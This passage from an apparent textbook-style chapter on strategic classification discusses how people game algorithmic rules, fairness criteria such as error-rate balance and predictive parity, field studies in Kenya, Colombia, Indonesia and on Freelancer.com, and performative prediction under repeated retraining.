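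In another of their examples, the rule rewards only signals between 0.85 and 1.08. This encourages cheating, because people who cheat land in that band more often than people who comply, whose signals tend to be too high. About 6.5% of people comply, the same as under the best negative cutoff, but 18% now cheat. Accuracy rises from 87% to 88%. Penn and Patty proved that both of these two-cutoff rules are more accurate than any single cutoff, but could not prove that either is the best possible rule.

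The more familiar remedy for a designer who wants compliance is to make cheating harder or more expensive, which is probably a better use of effort than moving the cutoff. If cheating were impossible in the first of these examples, a cutoff of 1, halfway between the two remaining groups, would produce 98% compliance. With cheating available, the same cutoff produces only 63%, because almost everyone who doesn't comply cheats. People are now choosing mainly between complying and cheating, so the best single cutoff is about 1.88, halfway between those two groups. Compliance there is 69%, so moving the cutoff can't recover most of the compliance lost to cheating.

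A rule that rewards a middle band of scores can also be correct when nobody responds to it. In the earlier example, dishonest scores were more spread out than honest ones. The very highest scores therefore came mostly from dishonest taxpayers, so penalising them is correct. The single-cutoff theorem does not apply there because a higher score is not always better evidence of honesty.

According to a note on Penn's preprint, the 2026 version of Penn and Patty's paper extends the analysis to any number of behaviours.

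### What the results depend on

A designer who uses a negative cutoff has to commit to it, because the data collected under it will favour a different rule. Once people have responded to the rule in Penn's example, only 13% comply, and the most accurate rule for that year's data would reward signals above about 2.4. Switching to that rule would raise accuracy from 80% to 87%. Higher signals are better evidence of compliance whatever the base rate, so refitting to the latest data will never produce a negative cutoff. Either someone chooses it with the population's response in mind, or an automated search finds it by trying rules on live populations and keeping whichever scores best. The automated search seems more likely.

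The model avoids the sudden jumps in the data that Jagadeesan and colleagues criticised, because costs vary and signals are noisy, but it still assumes that everybody understands the rule and knows how their choice affects their chances. If nobody in Penn's example reacted, the negative cutoff would be 71% accurate and the positive cutoff of −0.1 only 55%. The cutoff of 0.5 would remain 69% accurate, because it classifies both kinds of people equally well, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how many comply.

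The reversal also depends on people who would comply without an incentive but can easily be persuaded not to. The negative rule makes complying worth −0.36, so it changes the behaviour only of people whose cost of complying lies between −0.36 and 0, which is 9% of the population under a normal distribution of costs. Jung and colleagues allow for people who obey the law whatever the incentives. If all of the 23% who comply without an incentive were such people, a negative cutoff would add errors without changing anyone's behaviour, and the cutoff of −0.1 would be the most accurate rule. The reversal is therefore less plausible for tax evasion, where few honest people would start cheating to look suspicious, than for a choice about which many people are nearly indifferent.

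Finally, the designer has to know how costs are distributed. With an average cost of 0.5, the best positive cutoff in Penn's example is 81% accurate and the best negative one 75%. With an average cost of 1, the best negative cutoff is 85% accurate and the best positive one 76%. A designer who knew only that the average was somewhere between those values could not tell whether encouraging compliance or discouraging it would be more accurate. The compliance-maximising cutoff is 0.5 in both cases.

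## Checking what the rule does to groups and to individuals

A designer who maximises accuracy separately for two groups with different costs of complying may encourage compliance in one and discourage it in the other. Penn and Patty's *Algorithmic Classification* compares two such groups. The high-cost group is the population in Penn's earlier example. The low-cost group has the same signal and stakes, but its costs average 0.5 instead of 0.75.

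| | Low-cost group | High-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate rule | Reward signals above −0.2 | Reward signals below −1.4 |
| Comply without an incentive | 31% | 23% |
| Comply under the rule | 85% | 13% |
| TPR | 88% | 0.8% |
| FPR | 58% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 80% |

The rule is almost equally accurate for the two groups, but its error rates differ greatly, so an audit that compared only accuracy would miss the disparity. Someone who complies gets the favourable result 88% of the time in the low-cost group and less than 1% of the time in the high-cost group. Someone who doesn't comply is also seven times as likely to get it in the low-cost group as in the high-cost group.

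This can happen even when the groups differ only slightly. With these stakes and this signal, the most accurate rule changes from a positive cutoff to a negative one when the average cost passes about 0.71. Two groups with average costs of 0.70 and 0.73 would have compliance rates of 24% and 23% without an incentive, but about 82% and 14% under the most accurate rule for each group. Penn and Patty prove that for any stakes and any signal accuracy, some pair of cost distributions produces such a split. Better data therefore do not rule the problem out, although the proof does not show that real groups have such costs.

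Using one cutoff for everybody avoids the split. If the groups are equally large, the most accurate shared cutoff is about −0.15, which lowers overall accuracy only slightly, from 80.6% to 80.0%. Compliance is then 86% in the low-cost group and 80% in the high-cost group.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Separate rules can also create a difference between groups that started out identical. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, study employers who see each worker's group and a noisy test result before deciding whom to promote. Workers choose beforehand whether to become qualified, weighing the investment required against the better chance of promotion.

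In one version of their example, the test has three results: pass, fail and unclear. Qualified workers pass 70% of the time, unqualified workers fail 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. Promotion is worth 0.7 to a worker, and the costs of becoming qualified are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The employer loses one and a half times as much by promoting an unqualified worker as it gains by promoting a qualified one, so promoting people with unclear results pays only if at least half of the group is qualified.

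Suppose employers think well of a group and promote its unclear cases. Qualified workers are certain of promotion, and unqualified ones get it 20% of the time. The incentive to qualify is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 56% qualify, which confirms the employers' belief. If employers think badly of a group and reject its unclear cases, qualified workers are promoted 70% of the time and unqualified ones never are. The incentive falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% qualify, and this belief is confirmed too. Two groups with the same costs can therefore settle at 56% and 49% qualified, with employers promoting 65% of the first and 34% of the second.

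If an employer refitted a model every year to each group's results, its predictions for each group would be correct, and the employer would keep both beliefs. A single employer in a large market could not change the pattern by trusting the second group, because workers decide whether to become qualified before they know which employer they will meet. An employer with its own long-term workforce could learn more by trying a different standard and seeing whether more people qualify.

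A quota that requires equal promotion rates may not help either. If the distrusted group is less than about 8% of the workforce in this example, employers can meet the quota most cheaply by promoting about a fifth of the group's members who fail the test. Members then have less reason to qualify, and the qualified share drops from 49% to 44%. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronising, but show that under other conditions a quota removes the stereotype. In a laboratory test by Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), participants reproduced most features of the good outcome but diverged from the predicted patronising one, so the evidence supports the harmful effect less strongly than the theory does.

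Coate and Loury consider a simpler remedy, requiring employers to treat equal test results equally. They set it aside because a regulator can seldom see everything an employer relied on. This objection is weaker for an automated classifier, because the institution using it can record the inputs and cutoffs and show them to an auditor.

### The same cutoff at different prices

A shared cutoff treats groups differently if one can game it more cheaply. In the earlier loan example, raising a score cost $10 a point, a loan was worth $400, and applicants were qualified if they started at 600 or more. Suppose this still holds for group A, half of the 1,000 applicants, but members of group B, the other half, pay $20 a point and so can raise their scores by at most 20 points. The cutoff that sorts applicants perfectly would then be 640 for group A and 620 for group B.

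At a cutoff of 630, the lender's only errors are accepting 25 unqualified applicants from group A and rejecting 25 qualified ones from group B. Accuracy is 95% in both groups, but the errors harm only applicants in B. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove that errors follow this pattern under any cutoff worth considering if the lender cannot use group membership.

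The lender could subsidise group B's efforts, but Hu and colleagues show that a subsidy can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender minds rejecting good borrowers slightly more than accepting bad ones, so it uses a cutoff of 620. A subsidy then lowers group B's cost to $10 a point. Everyone can now move 40 points, so the lender raises the cutoff to 640 and classifies all applicants correctly. Only the lender benefits from this change. In group A, those who start between 580 and 600 lose their loans, and those between 600 and 640 pay more to qualify. No one in group B gains a loan, and a member who starts at 610 now pays $300 to reach the cutoff, even with the subsidy, up from $200.

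This result concerns subsidies for gaming. Helping people comply, for instance by giving small traders free bookkeeping software, changes the target as well as the signal.

### Two fairness criteria and their conflict

Designers usually check for unfairness by comparing statistics across groups. *Error-rate balance* requires the same true and false positive rates in every group, so that people who behave alike have the same chance of a favourable result. *Predictive parity* requires a favourable result to be equally good evidence of compliance in every group. In other words, precision must be equal. (Some definitions also require an unfavourable result to be equally good evidence of noncompliance.)

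All three examples so far violate error-rate balance. Patty and Penn (2023) show that, under certain conditions, this criterion is equivalent to envy-freeness, the idea from economics that nobody should prefer another person's treatment to their own. In the opening example, every member of the high-cost group would prefer the low-cost group's rule, because under it they would have a better chance of the favourable result whether or not they comply.

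The two criteria conflict when base rates differ. By Bayes' rule, for people who receive the favourable result,

odds of having complied = odds of compliance in the group × (TPR ÷ FPR).

If the error rates are equal, the last factor is the same for both groups, so groups with different base rates have different precision. With the tax authority's cutoff of 0, TPR is 84% and FPR is 50%. Of the people the authority leaves alone, 87% are honest in a group where 80% are honest overall, and 63% are honest in a group where 50% are. To equalise precision, the authority would have to give the groups different error rates.

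In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn trace this result to a 2016 theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and to Chouldechova's independent 2017 proof. A rule can satisfy both criteria only if the groups have equal base rates or if certain errors never occur, as with perfect prediction.

The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Yet a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Because the groups had different rates of recorded reoffending, an imperfect tool could not have achieved both predictive parity and equal error rates.

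The criteria also matter to different people. Patty and Penn point out that a qualified job applicant cares most about the true positive rate, while an employer cares most about the share of hires who are qualified. Error rates affect behaviour more than that share does, because they determine how much a person gains by complying.

The cutoff that maximises compliance depends only on the signal, so if the signal works equally well for both groups, their error rates are automatically equal. If the signal is noisier for one group, a shared cutoff generally gives unequal error rates.

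### Changing the stakes until behaviour matches

The impossibility theorem takes base rates as given. If compliance depends on the rule, the designer can try to make the base rates equal. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, which Penn and Patty completed in April 2026, proves that a designer who can set different stakes for each group can always satisfy both criteria.

The designer begins by equalising the error rates. Suppose the tax authority's score has a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 50% for group X, but is noisier for group Y, with rates of 75% and 50%. The authority can make its decisions about X as noisy as those about Y by following the score 73% of the time and tossing a coin otherwise. Honest members of X then get the favourable result 75% of the time and dishonest ones 50%, as in Y. This discards useful information about X. Penn and Patty use the method to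 prove that a solution exists, and they don't claim it is the best one.

The designer then adjusts the stakes. The gap between TPR and FPR is now 25 points in both groups, so the incentive to comply is a quarter of the stakes. Suppose the cost of complying averages 0 in X and 1 in Y, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With stakes of 4 for everyone, the incentive is 1, and 84% of X but only 50% of Y complies. Doubling Y's stakes to 8 raises its incentive to 2 and its compliance to 84%. The groups now have the same error rates and base rates, and so the same confusion matrix. In both, 89% of the people who get the favourable result have complied.

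The price is that the same decision has different consequences. A penalty, compared with a favourable result, now costs a member of Y twice as much as a member of X. Penn and Patty therefore add two criteria. *Equal stakes* requires a decision to have the same consequences in every group. *Aligned incentives* requires that the rule not push any group's compliance below the level it would have without an incentive. (In the summary of their article *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, Penn and Patty use "aligned incentives" for a different condition, that a rule give different groups similar incentives. The opening example fails both versions.)

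Equal stakes and equal error rates give both groups the same incentive. Compliance rates are then equal only if the same share of each group has costs below that incentive. This is impossible in the example above, because costs are higher throughout group Y. But suppose the standard deviation of costs in X is 2 instead of 1. Without an incentive, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. An incentive of 2 raises compliance to 84% in both groups, and all four criteria hold.

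Equal stakes can also achieve parity by lowering compliance in both groups. If costs in X again average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, but those in Y average −1, the only shared incentive that equalises compliance is −2. The rule must then punish compliance, which falls from 50% in X and 84% in Y to 16% in both. Penn and Patty prove that all four criteria are compatible if and only if the same share of each group has costs below some value that is zero or higher.

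This section's opening example needs much smaller adjustments. The signal is equally good for both groups, so no coin tosses are needed. With a shared cutoff of −0.1 and stakes of 5, 87% of the low-cost group and 81% of the high-cost group comply, and precision is 91% for the low-cost group and 87% for the high-cost group. Raising the high-cost group's stakes to about 5.8 closes both gaps. Most of the original inequality came from the separate rules. A designer could reasonably accept the remaining four-point gap in precision rather than defend unequal penalties.

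### Objections to group-specific stakes

Setting consequences by group membership is explicitly unequal treatment, and it may be illegal where the groups are defined by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam because no Black firefighter would have been promoted. An older case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), required employers to justify neutral rules that have unequal effects. Penn and Patty read *Griggs* as sometimes allowing unequal treatment as a remedy, though they do not claim that different stakes are ever the right remedy. *Ricci* suggests that an institution should not rely on their reading.

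They also reply that institutions already vary consequences, through means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. The comparison with fines is imperfect. Such fines charge poorer people less so that the penalty hurts everyone about equally, but Penn and Patty's method can require a larger difference in consequences for the group that already finds compliance harder.

Higher stakes also make the classifier's mistakes worse for compliant people. In the example with stakes of 4 and 8, a quarter of the compliant people in each group get the unfavourable result, and those in Y lose twice as much. The designer can partly address this by adding a reward instead of a larger fine, since only the difference between the two results affects behaviour. Someone in Y who is wrongly refused a bonus is no worse off than before. But someone has to pay for the bonuses, and people in X may ask why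 they get less for the same conduct.

A group's average cost of compliance is also a poor guide to any one member's cost. Some people in Y find compliance easier than most people in X do, yet they would still get the larger reward. Lowering the cost of compliance directly would avoid this problem if the help went to those who need it. Penn and Patty answer that costs may be impossible to observe or change, whereas institutions routinely adjust penalties. But their method requires the designer to know how costs are distributed in each group. It also works only for behaviour that people can still change, which excludes past convictions and medical diagnoses.

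Even when a population isn't divided into groups, someone has to decide how high the stakes of classification should be. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy* (Penn and Patty, 2023) notes that legislatures often regulate these stakes instead of the algorithm. Abolishing cash bail, for example, lowers the stakes of a high risk score. If the stakes are large enough, a designer can produce almost any level of compliance by choosing the rule.

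They then let the people being classified vote on the stakes, and the penalties fund the rewards. If the resulting rule uses the signal at all, compliance ends up at the level the median voter prefers, whatever the designer wants. Voters can also set the stakes to zero, which disables an algorithm that a city has designed to encourage offences and collect fines. But a vote can leave the voters, the designer and society worse off. The model treats the population as one group, so it does not show whether a majority would choose fair stakes for a minority.

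### A more punitive designer who leaves everyone better off

Equal statistics do not show whether people are well off under a rule. A person with cost c can expect to receive the larger of

r × TPR − c, from complying, and r × FPR, from not complying.

In Penn and Patty's example, costs follow a standard normal distribution and the stakes are 2. Signals are centred on 1 for people who comply and 0 for those who don't, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the two groups' signals hardly overlap. One designer maximises accuracy, while the other also values accuracy but gets an extra half point for every person penalised.

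| | Accuracy only | Accuracy plus a taste for punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.462 | 0.125 |
| Comply | 98% | 96% |
| Favourable result if they comply | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Favourable result if they don't | almost 0% | 11% |
| Share of population penalised | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The punitive designer gains 1.5 points from penalising someone who didn't comply but only 1 point from rewarding someone who did. It therefore wants more people to break the rule, and encourages this by letting some rule-breakers escape the penalty. People who comply are still almost certain of the favourable result. Those who don't can expect to gain 0.21 from their new chance of escaping, which is enough to make about 1.4% of the population stop complying. Everyone is better off in expectation, although more people are penalised.

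The example shows that a designer's motives are a poor guide to how people fare, but it is a weaker argument for leniency. With the stakes fixed, lowering any positive cutoff raises both TPR and FPR, so everyone being classified gains. By that standard, the best policy would be to penalise nobody. The calculation leaves out the people harmed by noncompliance, such as the other taxpayers who make up for unpaid tax. It also averages over each person's possible outcomes, as judged before the signal arrives. People who stop complying and then get caught end up slightly worse off than if they had complied.

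## Measuring how people respond

The corrections in earlier sections depend on how far people change a feature when a rule rewards them for it. Records from before the rule's launch do not contain this number. In the earlier model with squared costs, someone who gains w from each unit of a feature changes it by w ÷ c, where c measures how hard the feature is to change.

A designer can therefore offer a known reward, record the change and solve for c. If a payment of 2 cents a text makes people send 50 more texts a week, c is 0.04. (Gaming ability, g in the lending example, is 1 ÷ c.)

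### Paying people to use their phones differently

In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight estimated c for several dozen features of phone use in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They modelled the experiment on digital credit, in which lenders score applicants by how they use their phones. People game these scores. Bloomberg reported that a swindler spent months using 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals, then took $30,000 in a day.

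Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead. Participants kept an app on their phones for about 16 weeks, and each week it assigned them a payment rule at random. In control weeks the payment did not depend on what they did. In other weeks the app paid for one behaviour at a random rate, which was sometimes negative. For example, one rule paid 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings.

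People changed most of the behaviours that the app paid for, but by very different amounts. For the same reward, they changed the number of texts they sent 49 times as much as the number of people they called during working hours. The table gives some of the estimated costs and the weekly change that each implies for a reward of 1 cent per unit.

| Feature | c | Change for 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
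| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| People who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | almost none |

The last figure probably means only that nobody responded measurably at the rates offered. Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. For example, rewards for missed incoming calls seemed to increase texting, perhaps because people texted their contacts to ask for a call. Björkegren and colleagues left these side effects out of their final estimates because the data were too noisy to measure them precisely.

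People also differed in how easily they could game the rules. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier than the rest, so a lender could not have predicted most of the variation by asking people about their skills. The differences between people were largest for the features that were easiest to change on average.

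### The standard rule and the manipulation-aware rule

Björkegren and colleagues then built two rules for guessing a participant's income, each with at most three features. They fitted the standard rule to data from the control weeks. For the manipulation-aware rule, they used the estimated costs to predict how people would behave under each set of weights, then judged the weights on that predicted behaviour, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure.

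Each week, the standard rule added 0.63 cents to the payment for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the payment for calls, at 0.54 cents each, but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents each. It dropped the payment for texts received and instead deducted 0.12 cents for each evening text.

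In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as high earners. The researchers randomised which rule the app used and whether participants saw the rule's weights and a calculator showing what each change would earn. The table gives the typical error, which is the root mean squared difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's income.

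| | Standard rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if nobody games | $3.574 | $3.583 |
| Forecast if disclosed and gamed | $3.672 | $3.585 |
| Measured, secret | $3.549 | $3.525 |
| Measured, disclosed | $3.675 | $3.484 |

On the old data, the standard rule's error was one cent lower than the other rule's. Once people could see the weights, it was 19 cents higher, a difference of about 5%. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everybody the same amount would have given an error of roughly $3.60, and the standard rule probably did no better than that when its weights were disclosed.

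These differences are small, and each measured figure comes from only 74 to 90 person-weeks. The manipulation-aware rule also did better when disclosed than the forecast that assumed no gaming. Disclosure can in theory improve predictions, for instance if high earners respond more readily than others, but chance is the simpler explanation here.

Across all the traits they tested, Björkegren and colleagues found that disclosure worsened the standard rule's performance by 17% and the manipulation-aware rule's by 6%. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), gave these figures as 23% and 8%. Disclosure worsened the manipulation-aware rule's performance less in both versions, but the exact percentages evidently depend on choices in the analysis.

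A designer can make the same forecast before publishing anything. Paying for single features reveals that the institution records them, but not whether or how much they count in the rule. Even a rough estimate of the costs can be far better than assuming that nobody will respond. In one simulation, which the researchers designed so that the standard rule would fail badly, that rule had a squared error of 3,961 once people responded. A rule based on the true costs had an error of 1.9, and one that assumed costs twice as high and ignored side effects between features had an error of 10.8.

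### Poverty scores in Colombia

Free health insurance is a stronger incentive than a few dollars for a week of phone calls. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied Colombia's Census of the Poor, for which municipalities interviewed households between 1994 and 2003. A formula converted answers about housing, utilities, education and family into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, for other programmes. The records cover about 18 million urban residents.

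Municipal officials learned the formula some time after July 1997. The distribution of scores then developed a sharp break at exactly 47, with far more families just on the eligible side than just above it. To check whether poverty itself had changed, Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from household surveys of 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to appear poor, and found smooth distributions. The numbers of interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods also stayed roughly constant, so officials had not simply become better at finding poor families.

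The records also contain clues to who did it. Camacho and Conover looked for municipalities where an unusual share of families gave almost identical answers in the same month. Of those families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% had their interviews after 1997. Most recorded scores matched the formula, so the manipulators had generally changed the answers and let the software compute the result. (A few municipalities were less careful and recorded many scores of zero, which no set of answers can produce.)

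The break was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests politicians traded eligibility for votes. There is weaker evidence that the break was smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers. Households may also have lied, and there were stories of families hiding assets or borrowing children. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation that followed the formula's release was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

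An official who knows the formula and controls the data entry can change many records with little effort for each, so a model in which each person changes their own signal through their own effort does not fit this case well. The designer then needs to know what deters the official, including the chance of getting caught, more than what deters the families.

### Televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia also uses a census of household assets to decide who gets help. In *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested whether asking about an asset makes people hide it or stop buying it. In randomly selected provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards to its census of 25 million households.

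In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions than households elsewhere. Björkegren and colleagues put the under-reporting at 16%. The difference later faded. Banerjee and colleagues found no change in actual television sales, or in reported or actual SIM card ownership, and concluded that any distortion of what people buy is probably small.

This result conflicts less with the Colombian one than it first appears to. Banerjee and colleagues use "distortion" to mean people going without things they would otherwise have bought, and they found none. But a classifier uses people's answers, and for a while the answers about televisions were wrong. In Colombia, too, the records changed, while household surveys showed no matching change in living conditions. Lying about a television is much easier than giving it up, so in both countries people gamed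 the signal in the easiest way.

Manipulation in Colombia was nevertheless more persistent and much better targeted. Officials there knew the whole formula and the cutoff, while an Indonesian household could infer from a new census question only that televisions might count. A mayor could also gain from every altered record, whereas a household could alter only its own answers. The Kenyan results fit this explanation, since participants tended to change their behavior in the rewarded direction only when they could see the weights.

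The studies also differ in design. The Indonesian study compared provinces with and without two extra questions, which measures the effect of those questions but would not detect officials who altered answers in every province alike. The result is therefore good evidence that households will not change how they live because of a census question, but it gives little evidence that local politicians would not exploit a published cutoff.

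### When a signal becomes almost free to produce

Any estimate of c can go out of date. Freelancers used to have to read a job description and write a reply to send an employer a well-tailored application. AI writing tools do both in seconds. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the effect on Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs. They used data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, and had a language model grade how well applications fitted the job on a scale from 0 to 18.

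Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising an application's grade by one standard deviation improved its chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $150. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it took effort, and hired workers who had spent longer on their applications were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In the data from after March 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result among hired workers. The later sample is smaller, with 1,659 hires compared with 8,185 before, but it is large enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the old one. Time spent on the application still predicted success, but employers could not see how much time a worker had spent. Among applications written with the platform's AI tool, those that took less time had higher grades.

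The applications' grades varied more than before, so an employer could still rank them easily, but the ranking was a much weaker guide to who would do the job well. A designer who monitored only the spread of scores would have missed the problem.

These comparisons are between two periods that also differed in other ways. The average number of applications per job, for instance, rose from 29 to 63. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, revised November 2026) comes closer to isolating the tool's effect. The platform introduced the tool in April 2023 without warning, and only for workers on certain paid plans. Employers could not see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs over eight months.

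Cui and colleagues compared how applications changed for workers with and without access to the tool. They measured tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with the job description. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers whose letters had been the most generic gained the most, which narrowed the differences employers had relied on. These estimates assume that the effect of GPT-4, released five weeks earlier, had already stabilized. Workers with access also got 5% more callbacks, but this result did not hold when the researchers relaxed their assumptions.

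Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for applications written without the tool, so people who still wrote their own letters lost much of the benefit of tailoring them. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than first-time employers did. Employers also gave more weight to reputation scores, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. That is a reasonable response when tailoring becomes a less reliable signal, but it makes it harder for new workers to get started.

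Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT, then simulated what would happen if written applications gave employers no information. Employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fall by 5%. This happens partly because abler workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when employers rely more on price. Reputation and other visible characteristics are also a poor replacement for written applications, since they explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

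Employers still valued tailoring at $15, so the real market had not completely lost the signal. Cui and colleagues found no clear change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in wages, in the five months after the tool's launch. This does not refute the simulation, because those overall figures can stay the same while the jobs go to different people. But the 19% is an estimate of what would happen if written applications became worthless, and nobody has observed that outcome. Both datasets end by July 2024, and writing tools have improved considerably since then, so written applications may now be closer to worthless.

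### Estimating the response to a new rule

A designer can get a first estimate of these costs without an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different kinds of phone use. The costs they guessed were generally too low, and had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule that used these guesses still did substantially better than the standard rule for one of two traits, and negligibly worse for the other. Market prices can also help. When 1,000 fake Instagram likes cost $6 and 1,000 fake retweets cost $25, retweets are probably harder to fake.

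The next step is to vary the rule at random. An institution with no rule yet can pay for single features, as in Kenya. One that already has a rule can raise one weight at a time for randomly chosen groups. It should record how much the signal varies within each group as well as the average, because the average does not show how much gaming ability differs between people. In the lending model the signal is n + w × g, so its variance is

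variance of n + 2w × covariance of n and g + w² × variance of g.

Three groups with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 give three equations for the three unknowns. If the signal's variance is 1 in the first group, 1.25 in the second and 2 in the third, then n and g each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The best committed weight for these values was 0.59. The groups have to be large, because even with 1,000 people in each and normally distributed signals, the estimated variance of g would have a standard error of about 0.3.

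A short experiment misses what people learn over months and the businesses that emerge to teach them. It can also mislead if the treatment and control groups affect each other. On Freelancer.com, a comparison of workers with and without the AI tool could not have shown how much less employers trusted all workers' letters, because the loss of trust affected both groups. Randomising whole regions, as the Indonesian government did, reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

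If the rule has a cutoff, the designer can also look for bunching, an unusual cluster of people just on the favourable side. In the loan example, the designer could divide the loan's $400 value by the 40-point gap below the cutoff to get the cost of $10 a point. The gap is rarely this clear in real data, so the designer needs a comparison distribution from people with nothing at stake, such as the one from the Colombian household surveys, to estimate how many scores have moved.

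Finding no cluster does not prove that nobody games the rule. People who misjudge the cutoff end up scattered around it, and a careful manipulator can aim well past it. A rule with graded results has no cutoff to examine. Researchers also can't tell from a cluster alone whether people gamed the score or improved, since a borrower who pays off debts until they qualify also lands just past the cutoff. If the cluster comes from manipulation, people just above and below the cutoff are no longer comparable. Researchers often compare these groups to measure a programme's benefits, and Camacho and Conover warn that this method fails when manipulators have sorted families around the cutoff.

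To tell gaming from improvement, the designer has to audit a random sample against the true target. In the tax example, 773 of 1,000 taxpayers had passing scores, and 800 were honest. Suppose that a year later 793 pass, which could be because 100 dishonest taxpayers have learned to game the score or because 59 have become honest. The scores fit both explanations, but the honest share would be 80% in the first case and about 86% in the second. Audits of 400 random returns before and after would barely distinguish the two, since the difference between the audits has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

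An audit is slow when the target is something like loan repayment, and impossible when nobody can establish the truth. It also measures behaviour only under the rule in force, so to learn how people would behave under a different rule, the authority has to audit a sample from each randomised group. If taxpayers know about the audits, some will report honestly because of them, and the authority may wrongly attribute that honesty to the score.

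## Retraining on data the classifier has shaped

Experiments and audits are expensive, so many institutions respond to worsening predictions by refitting the model to newer data. In the lending example, a lender who did this every year settled on a weight of 0.68, although committing to 0.59 would have given a lower loss. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt analysed when repeated refitting converges and how good the resulting model is. Their analysis covers gaming, changed behaviour and the effects of the institution's own decisions, because it depends only on how the data change. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the underlying idea to Morgenstern's 1928 work on economic forecasting.

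### The map from models to data

Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, such as its weights. The framework assumes a map D that assigns to every θ the data the institution would see after deploying that model. D covers models nobody has tried, so the institution normally doesn't know D. D also stays fixed over time, so deploying the same model twice would produce the same kind of data.

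The *performative risk* of a model θ is its average loss on D(θ), the data that deploying it would produce. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A model θ is stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), even though deploying another model could produce different data.

An institution can check stability by refitting once and seeing whether the model changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), points out that optimality is much harder to confirm. The institution would have to know how well every other model would do on the data it would itself produce.

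When people respond strategically, the performative optimum is the rule a committed designer would choose. The weight of 0.59 was therefore an optimum, and 0.68 was a stable model. Penn's negative cutoff was also an optimum, where the loss is the share of people misclassified.

### A forecast that changes the outcome

The example in Perdomo and colleagues is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. It can also describe loans. Half of the borrowers have a good record (x = 1) and half have a poor one (x = −1). The lender forecasts that a borrower will repay with probability ½ + θx. Borrowers with a better forecast get a lower interest rate, which makes repayment easier, so the true probability is

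½ + μx + εθx.

Here μ is the effect of the record alone, and ε is how strongly repayment responds to the forecast. If both are 0.2, a borrower with a good record repays with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ.

Suppose the lender starts with θ = 0, a forecast of 50% for everybody. Then 70% of the borrowers with good records repay, so the first refit gives θ = 0.2. Under that model 74% repay, and the second refit gives 0.24. The third gives 0.248, and the sequence settles at 0.25, where a forecast of 75% produces a repayment rate of 75%. In general, the stable model is θ = μ ÷ (1 − ε).

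If the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the performative risk is

¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This is lowest at θ = μ ÷ (1 − 2ε), or 0.333.

| Model | θ | Forecast for a good record | True repayment rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

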